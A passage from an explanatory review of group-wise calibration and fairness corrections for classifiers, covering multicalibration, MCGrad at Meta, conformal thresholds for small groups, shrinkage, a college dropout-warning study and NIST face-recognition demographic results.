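| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

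Multicalibration did not significantly improve the top three models, which were already fairly well calibrated. It helped the other three, but for naive Bayes, isotonic regression provided nearly all of the gain without group labels or tuning.

The last column makes the original algorithm look better than it was. The algorithm reached the same error whatever model it started from, probably because the best setting gave it all the data and left none to train the starting model. Its accuracy was 83.5% in every row, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 17% of MEPS cases are positive, so predicting "no" for everyone would be almost as accurate as the algorithm, at 83%.

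On HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, multicalibration lowered the worst group's calibration error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. Holding back training data for the correction also clearly reduced accuracy on this dataset. A neural network had its best worst-group calibration when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but its best accuracy when only 10% did. Choosing the split with the best calibration lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Using the same data for training and correction avoids this choice, but it often made calibration worse. On a dataset of credit card defaults, reusing the data raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

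Multicalibration was more useful for large image and text models, where the original algorithm improved worst-group calibration in five of six cases. In a model for detecting cancer in tissue slides, it reduced the error from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six cases, and for a model for detecting toxic comments its error was lower than multicalibration's (0.032 compared with 0.043). Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary calibration first because it is fast and needs no tuning.

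Small groups limit what these experiments can show. In MEPS, which has 11,079 cases, a group with 0.5% of the data has about 55 people, and developers must divide them among training, calibration and testing. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the worst group's error could easily be due to chance.

### Later tests of multicalibration

Tax and colleagues designed MCGrad to need much less tuning and no list of groups. The developer names only the features to protect, such as age and race. MCGrad then fits a set of small decision trees that correct the model's predictions, using those features and the current prediction as inputs. It repeats this on the corrected predictions until the error on held-out cases stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

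The experiments compared methods on 11 tabular datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, and the table shows the average reduction in this measure.

| Method | Many automatically generated groups | Groups listed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A single set of boosted trees, given the listed groups | 12% | 51% |
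| Original multicalibration | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

These results look much more favourable to multicalibration than the earlier study's, but the amount of data explains part of the difference. On the generated groups, MCGrad reduced the measure by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but by only 4% on one of 30,000 and 3% on MEPS. Hansen and colleagues also tested on those two small datasets, so the two studies' results are largely consistent on the data they share. MCGrad also lowered the log-loss by 10% on average, which suggests that some of the gain came from better prediction rather than calibration alone.

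MCGrad's default settings indicate roughly how much data a correction needs in practice. Each branch of a tree must contain at least 160 cases, and the sum of $p(1-p)$ over those cases must reach at least 20, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Meeting the second requirement takes about 220 cases if each prediction is 10%, and about 420 if each is 5%.

Correcting only a group's average bias needs fewer labelled examples than correcting each score level. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated data with two sexes and two ethnic groups. A random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear regression but a larger average bias within groups, because least-squares regression with a group indicator makes the average training error in that group exactly zero. Each indicator adds only one coefficient to the model. When Ye and Li removed the indicators, the linear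 model's bias grew. They also found that multicalibration can improve calibration while increasing overall error, and that stopping early helps control this increase.

### When the outcomes are missing

Sometimes outcome labels are scarce rather than group labels. For example, a hospital may have a list of confirmed cases but no test results for anyone else. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that the hospital can still estimate miscalibration if it knows the overall disease rate.

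In the hospital example, 24.5% of patients are sick, and 12 of the 245 sick patients are in the smaller group and have a score of 0.3. These 12 make up $24.5\% \times 12/245$, or 1.2%, of all patients. The 20 patients in that group with that score make up 2% of all patients, so the score predicts that the sick patients among them make up $0.02 \times 0.3$, or 0.6%, of all patients. The difference is 0.6% of all patients, which is 30 percentage points within this set of 20. The hospital can calculate this without knowing which of the other patients are healthy. But if it wrongly believed the overall rate of sickness was 20%, it would estimate an error of 19 points instead of 30.

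They tested this and two other kinds of incomplete label on four tabular datasets, and the estimates mostly followed those from complete labels. Corrections fitted to incomplete labels could also improve models trained on complete ones. Even with complete labels, correction did not always reduce multicalibration error, partly because many models already had little error. Platt scaling, refitted for incomplete labels, was still a strong competitor on images and text, especially on ECE. One of the more favourable tabular comparisons used complete labels to choose the best correction, so it overstates what a hospital without complete labels could achieve.

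### Separate thresholds for 12 survey groups

Some of the clearest evidence on small groups comes from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Developers use calibration data to choose a threshold that should bring coverage to a target such as 90%.

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a Pew survey of 4,591 US adults. Their models predicted, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative each person expected AI's impact to be. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, and compared one threshold for everyone with a separate threshold for each group. The calibration set had 355 people in the largest group and 32 in the smallest. They repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data.

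The table shows the average gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups, in percentage points. The last column shows this gap when each group's threshold is moved part of the way towards the threshold shared by all groups.

| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Partly pooled thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Neural network | 13.0 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
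| Ordered logistic regression | 15.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 13.8 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Separate thresholds widened the gap for all three models that used information about the person, mainly because 32 people are too few to set a reliable threshold. Coverage for the whole group could range from about 80% to nearly 100%, depending on which 32 end up in the calibration set. Weighting people by their survey weights when setting the thresholds widened the gap further, to 17.7 points for XGBoost.

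However, these gaps also include chance differences in the test data, where the groups were just as small. A rough calculation suggests that even if every group had a true coverage of 90%, the best and worst groups would appear 10 to 12 points apart in a typical split. Before survey weighting, XGBoost's gap with one threshold was 11.5 points, so chance could account for most of it.

Averaging each group's coverage over all 100 splits removes much of this noise. With one threshold, XGBoost's average coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups, a spread of 5.6 points. With separate thresholds, the spread fell to 3.8 points, and coverage for the worst-served group, Black college graduates, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. Separate thresholds therefore reduced the systematic differences between groups but made the result of any single calibration less predictable.

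### When a pooled threshold fails

Pooling also has a problem that more data can't solve. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease up to four years ahead. Each forecast gave a range for every marker of the disease. Large errors were more common for patients with severe symptoms, so ranges wide enough to cover 90% of patients overall covered only 82.5% of this group.

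They also explain exactly how separate thresholds fail in very small groups. Suppose a group has $n$ calibration cases, and the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of their errors. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions among them, so the chance of coverage is

$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

With five cases, even a threshold set at the largest error gives average coverage of only 5/6, or 83%. A group needs at least nine cases for 90% average coverage and 19 for 95%, and a threshold from nine cases would still be very unreliable.

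Separate thresholds at first lowered coverage for the severe group from 82.5% to 77.5%. The researchers then split the patients into ten parts and calculated each patient's error with a model that had not trained on that patient, which let them combine errors from nine of the parts. This raised the average number of calibration visits per group and forecast period from about 17 to 78, and coverage in the severe group rose to 90%. That group had only 40 test visits, so the improvement from 82.5% to 90% amounts to three visits. Stronger evidence comes from tests across 17 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, where their full method raised coverage in the high-risk groups by 4.3 points on average, compared with one threshold for everyone.

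The full method also never lets a group's threshold fall below the pooled one. Zhong and colleagues prefer this to partial pooling, which would narrow the ranges for the patients who need wider ones. This floor works because a range that is too wide is only less informative. It doesn't carry over to probabilities, where overestimates lead to needless callbacks and underestimates lead to missed disease.

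### Pulling small groups towards the pooled map

For probabilities, the usual compromise is shrinkage, which takes a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the pooled one:

$$\text{weight on the group's own estimate} = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group and $m$ is the prior weight, which acts like $m$ extra people at the pooled rate. Suppose a group's observed rate is 10 points above the pooled prediction. With 50 people and a prior weight of 200, the group's own estimate gets a weight of 50/250, or 0.2, so the correction is 2 points instead of 10.

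Whether it helps to shrink a group's estimate toward the pooled one depends on the real gap between the group and the pooled estimate. If there is no gap, a separate estimate from 50 people is typically off by 7 points and the shrunken one by 1.4. If the gap is 10 points, the separate estimate is still off by about 7 points, the shrunken one by 8, and the pooled one by the full 10.

The same calculation gives the group size $n$ above which each option beats the pooled estimate. Let $d$ be the real gap and $v = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's true rate. A separate estimate has lower average squared error than the pooled one when $n > v/d^2$, and a shrunken estimate does when $n > v/d^2 - 2m$, where $m$ is the prior weight. The table uses a true rate near one half and a prior weight of 200, and treats the pooled estimate as free of sampling error.

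| Real gap | Separate beats pooled | Shrunken beats pooled | Separate beats shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | over 6 people | any number | over 6 people |
| 10 points | over 25 | any number | over 33 |
| 5 points | over 100 | any number | never |
| 2 points | over 625 | over 225 | never |
| 1 point | over 2,500 | over 2,100 | never |

These numbers of people are for a single score bin. A map with ten independent bins needs about ten times as many, or around 1,000 people to correct gaps of 5 points. If the gap is similar at every score, about 100 people are enough, because a single offset can be estimated from the whole group's data. When the true rate is near 10%, the thresholds for separate estimates all fall to roughly a third of these values, because rare outcomes vary less.

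A good prior weight depends on how much groups really differ. At rates near one half, a weight of 200 is right if the typical gap is about 3.5 points, and 50 is right if it is about 7. Rafe and Das used 50 for their partly pooled thresholds, so in a group of 45 people, the group's own threshold got 47% of the weight. Partial pooling gave smaller gaps than separate thresholds for all four models, and smaller gaps than a single threshold for three, although for XGBoost the advantage over a single threshold was only about 0.1 points, well within chance.

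Developers can estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data, but that estimate is noisy too. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) uses 200 resampled datasets to estimate how much to shrink new risk models. In small samples, the noise in this estimate removed much of the benefit of shrinkage, and the paper advises against using shrinkage as a general substitute for more data. Its results concern whole models, not group-specific maps, but the same difficulty arises when developers must estimate how much groups differ from only a few small groups.

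None of these experiments compares pooled, shrunken and separate probability maps while changing only the number of labelled people in a group. The group sizes in the table therefore come from arithmetic, and the break-even point for isotonic regression or Platt scaling remains uncertain. Researchers with a large dataset could measure it fairly easily by giving the calibrator 25, 50, 100 or 1,000 people from one group and testing each map on thousands of others.

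### Training with a few group labels

A small set of group labels can also help to label the remaining examples. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on the group-labelled examples to predict group membership, applies it to the rest of the training data, then uses group DRO on the true and predicted groups together. The group model also takes each example's outcome as input, which is available in training but not when the classifier is in use.

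The table shows worst-group accuracy when BARACK had 32 labelled examples from each group for training and another 32 for validation. JTT and EIIL had group labels for validation only.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 60.6% | 39.7% |
| JTT | none | 88.0% | 77.8% |
| EIIL | none | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| BARACK | 32 per group | 89.6% | 83.8% |
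| Group DRO | all | 90.9% | 89.3% |

BARACK's lead over the best method without training labels was small on both datasets, and on CelebA it was within the variation between runs. On a modified set of handwritten digits, EIIL was slightly ahead of BARACK. The gain over ordinary training was much larger and clearly real.

Sohoni and colleagues describe the labelled share as 1% to 33% of points, which appears to refer to the smallest group. On CelebA, BARACK began to outperform the methods that use no group labels in training at 16 labelled examples per group, which is about 1% of the blond men and a total of 64 training images. On Waterbirds, 32 examples are more than half of the smallest group.

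The predicted groups did not have to be very accurate. On a modified set of animal and vehicle photographs, the group model correctly classified only 68% of the examples in its worst group, yet BARACK's final worst-group accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 97.0% for group DRO with all the labels. When the researchers replaced the predictions with true labels randomly altered to have the same error rates, final accuracy was similar in most cases. Better group predictions still helped when labels were very scarce. With eight labelled examples per group, predicting groups with a method that also learned from unlabelled photographs raised final worst-group accuracy from 90.4% to 94.0%.

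CAPRA, the medical imaging method, also needed labels for only a small share of patients on the retina photographs. But neither set of experiments shows how many labels are needed to improve calibration, because both measured accuracy and related scores instead of calibration.

Errors in predicted groups probably matter more for separate calibration maps. Suppose the hospital has a model that correctly identifies 90% of each group, and that its mistakes are unrelated to disease. Among the 100 patients with a score of 0.3, it places 26 in the smaller group: 18 who belong there and 8 who don't. The disease rate among these 26 is 48%, so a map fitted to the predicted group gives them all a probability of 0.48. This is much closer than the original 0.3 to the smaller group's true rate of 60%, but it is still below the threshold of 0.5, so staff would send all 26 home.

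## Evidence from systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the model, the correction and the data, but organisations that use classifiers often have less freedom. A college that buys a prediction system may be able to change only the predictions it outputs. A company that runs its own models can change any part of them, but may not record its users' ethnicity.

### Corrections to a student warning system

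Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them early. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six post-hoc corrections for such a system at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't run the tests on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's records and applied the corrections without access to its internals. The college supplied group labels for age, gender, and domestic or international status. The researchers had no group-level figures from the live system, so they couldn't check how closely the replica matched it.

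In this study, "positive" means predicted to finish the programme in the time allowed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the system misses and no adviser contacts. The table shows the results by residency for a test set of 42,138 students. The last six rows all start from the calibrated scores.

| Method | Struggling students missed (domestic / international) | All students flagged (domestic / international) | Predictions changed |
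|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 37.4% / 41.3% | 29.6% / 14.4% | – |
| Isotonic calibration for each group | 43.8% / 56.3% | 24.4% / 8.4% | – |
| Bias mitigation | 43.8% / 77.3% | 24.4% / 4.4% | 706 |
| Reject option | 38.4% / 58.2% | 28.7% / 7.9% | 1,141 |
| Further logistic map for each group | 43.8% / 56.3% | 24.4% / 8.4% | 0 |
| Modification with bias scores | 43.8% / 55.1% | 24.4% / 8.8% | 76 |
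| One threshold, tuned for fairness | 49.9% / 56.4% | 20.6% / 8.4% | 942 |
| Thresholds that flag about half of each group | 16.4% / 8.7% | 53.0% / 56.4% | 15,485 |

The worst result came from bias mitigation, which raised the false positive rate for international students from 0.563 to 0.773. It works as follows:

1. Train a simple substitute model on the students' records, because the real model is off limits.
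2. For each student, compare the substitute's prediction with the one it would make if the student belonged to the other group.
3. Pick out the students whose predictions differ most.
4. If they belong to the disadvantaged group, replace their predictions with the substitute's prediction for the other group.

The code assumed the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students made up 42% of the records, so the method applied all 706 changes to them, even though the system already predicted success for 92% of international students and only 76% of domestic students. The published rates imply that roughly four in five of the 706 did not succeed. The correction therefore removed nearly half of the struggling international students on the advisers' list. The result was the same in all 20 repetitions with different random seeds.

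The method also wrongly assumes that a prediction of success is a benefit, as a loan approval would be. In this system, students get help if they are predicted to fail. International students already had the higher rate of missed cases, so they needed fewer predictions of success.

The smallest gender group was "unknown", with 42 students in the test data. It combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing from the records. None of these students met the method's criteria, so the method changed no predictions. The system still missed 56% of struggling women and 41% of struggling men.

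McConvey and colleagues then defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success, in this case the domestic students. Bias mitigation now had no effect. The reject option reverses borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. It missed 46.2% of struggling international students instead of 58.2%, but 49.9% of struggling domestic students instead of 38.4%.

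Contrary to their argument, a college in this position could detect such an error. It has the predictions and the group labels, so it could compare the two groups' rates before and after the correction. The rule about group size was part of their own adaptation of the method, so the result is more a warning about implementation than a test of the original.

### What calibration did for the students

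With over 17,000 calibration records in each residency group, the isotonic step was close to an oracle. It made the system miss more struggling students in both groups, and the gap between the groups grew from 4 percentage points to 12.5. This is probably because the replica had trained on artificially balanced data and underestimated everyone's chance of success. Calibration raised the predictions to match the real success rates, which the published figures imply were about 66% for domestic students and 84% for international students. This moved more students above the cut-off of about 0.5.

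Calibration also reduced the number of successful students the system flagged by mistake. Based on the published rates, accuracy rose from about 79% to 80% for domestic students and from 88% to 90% for international students. Worst-group accuracy therefore improved slightly, but more of the students who needed help went without it. A college that considers a missed student worse than an unnecessary meeting would need a different cut-off, and enough advisers to see the extra students.

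Fitting an additional logistic map for each group changed no predictions for gender or residency and only 23 for age. This suggests that the remaining gaps came mostly from different success rates, which calibrating each group separately is not meant to remove. The study reports error rates but doesn't report calibration error for any group, so it doesn't show how trustworthy the probabilities became.

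The title refers to corrections that improve the measure on an institution's dashboard while leaving students no better off. Applying modification with bias scores to gender was the clearest case. It predicted success for nearly everyone, which raised the share of successful students correctly identified to over 99% for both women and men and almost closed the gap between them. But the share of struggling students it missed rose to 84% among women and 73% among men.

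### Multicalibration at Meta

Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad, a multicalibration method that Meta researchers developed, is part of hundreds of Meta's models and makes over a million predictions a second.

MCGrad works on log-odds. If $F_{t-1}$ is the log-odds of the current prediction $f_{t-1}$, each round computes

$$F_t(x) = \theta_t\,\bigl[F_{t-1}(x) + h_t(x, f_{t-1}(x))\bigr]$$

Here $h_t$ is a set of boosted decision trees, small trees fitted one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The number $\theta_t$ is usually very close to 1 and compensates for the deliberately small steps used in fitting the trees.

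Because the trees use the current prediction as well as the features $x$, a branch can pick out a group such as people over 60 with predictions between 0.2 and 0.4. If positive outcomes are more common in that group than predicted, the tree raises the log-odds for that branch, and nobody has to list the group in advance. The new predictions may be wrong in new places, so MCGrad runs several rounds, including 35 on one public dataset.

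In the hospital example, MCGrad would not correct the smaller group's score of 0.3, because only 20 patients have that score and its default settings require at least 160 cases in a branch.

MCGrad also saves time because it doesn't need a list of groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 and 5,019 for two methods that check each listed group.

Meta's own researchers ran live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, on Looper, a model-training platform the company has released publicly. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and the MCGrad versions of those models went into production. Exact figures survive for only four models. In the three with a recorded Brier score, the score fell by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

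On a second, internal platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad on test data in two periods. PRAUC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking and is useful when positives are rare.

| Measure | Models that improved (first / second period) | Median change | Change at the worst tenth of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 86% / 86% | −54% / −58% | +8% / +26% |
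| Log-loss | 89% / 80% | −1.4% / −0.9% | +0.02% / +1.8% |
| AUROC | 80% / 79% | +0.2% / +0.2% | −0.2% / −0.4% |
| PRAUC | 77% / 75% | +0.3% / +0.1% | −2.1% / −4.9% |

In the typical model, calibration improved a great deal and prediction improved a little. An increasing function of the score alone could not have produced the gains in AUROC and PRAUC, so MCGrad is partly a second classifier, like Brown and Russell's method for face verification. On the second platform, MCGrad was compared with models that had no added calibration step, so a function of the score alone might have achieved some of the reduction in ECE.

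MCGrad is meant to leave a model unchanged if the first round doesn't help on held-out data. But about a quarter of the models in the second period lost roughly 1% or more of their PRAUC. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst results and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. They acknowledge that MCGrad may also make predictions worse when populations change without any such mistake.

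None of the published production results are broken down by demographic group. The researchers checked race, gender and age only on public datasets, where MCGrad received those attributes as inputs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that MCGrad needs no list of groups, but not that it needs no group labels. If a model's inputs don't include or reveal ethnicity, MCGrad can't correct calibration errors specific to ethnic groups.

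Tax and colleagues also report that engineers struggled to say which groups to protect, and would not accept a loss in overall predictive performance in return for multicalibration. Meta's experience suggests that companies will adopt such a correction when it improves the product as a whole. An engineer can make that decision without checking whether the correction helps the worst-served group.

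### Face recognition at one threshold

The best public figures on group differences in commercial products come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST has group labels because its photographs come from border crossings and visa applications, which record each person's sex and country of birth. It uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and mostly avoids countries with a lot of recent migration from other continents.

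For one-to-one comparison, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 0.003% of pairs overall, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the false match rate for pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives these results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023:

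| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest. These are selected examples from one algorithm, and the pattern varies between developers. Some Chinese algorithms, for instance, have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

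False match rates also differ widely between groups in database searches. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women to someone in the database about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, and West African women 19 times as often. Another algorithm kept every group within three times the rate for Eastern European women, so differences of this size are not inevitable.

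Part of the factor of 200 comes from the database, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances of a false match. If false matches rose in proportion to group size, a factor of about 60 would remain. West African women were the smallest group in the database, so group size can't explain their higher rate.

Because of this effect, a rate from one database doesn't carry over to another. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, where the first group's false match rate is 100 times the second's. Searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the database, produces 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second, a ratio of only 25.

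NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. It also explains that operators use a single threshold because the system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. This limitation is a practical obstacle to an oracle even where the law permits one, and it motivates post-hoc methods that work from the face itself.

False matches occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. A calibration map can correct such a shift if the system can identify the people it applies to. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on the quality of the photographs. NIST mentions poor lighting of dark-skinned people and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. These problems are better fixed by changing how the photographs are taken than by adjusting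 the scores.

Grother advises operators to measure false matches, watch for differences in use, raise the threshold if necessary and avoid algorithms with large differences between groups. Raising a shared threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but the system also fails to recognise more people. The advice doesn't include a separate threshold for each group.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence includes results by group from a live system both before and after a correction. Meta published results from before and after a correction but did not break them down by group. NIST publishes results by group for algorithms as submitted, but does not say which corrections a developer has already built in or which an operator might add. The Ontario study reports results by group before and after a correction, but for a replica rather than a live system.

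Few organisations publish results from systems in use, and those that do choose what to release. A company has little reason to report that a correction made its product worse for older users, so more published successes would not show how often these methods help.

Past records from a working system can also mislead, because the system's predictions affect the outcomes. The Ontario college has run support programmes for years, but the researchers had no records of which students received help. If a flagged student finished because an adviser helped, the flag looks like a mistake in the data. A correction that sends help to different students will change their outcomes too, and old records can't show by how much.

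A live experiment avoids much of this problem by randomly assigning people to the corrected or uncorrected system and comparing outcomes within each group. Meta already runs such tests. It could report the results by group for any attribute it records, such as age, though reliable results for small groups would require long tests.
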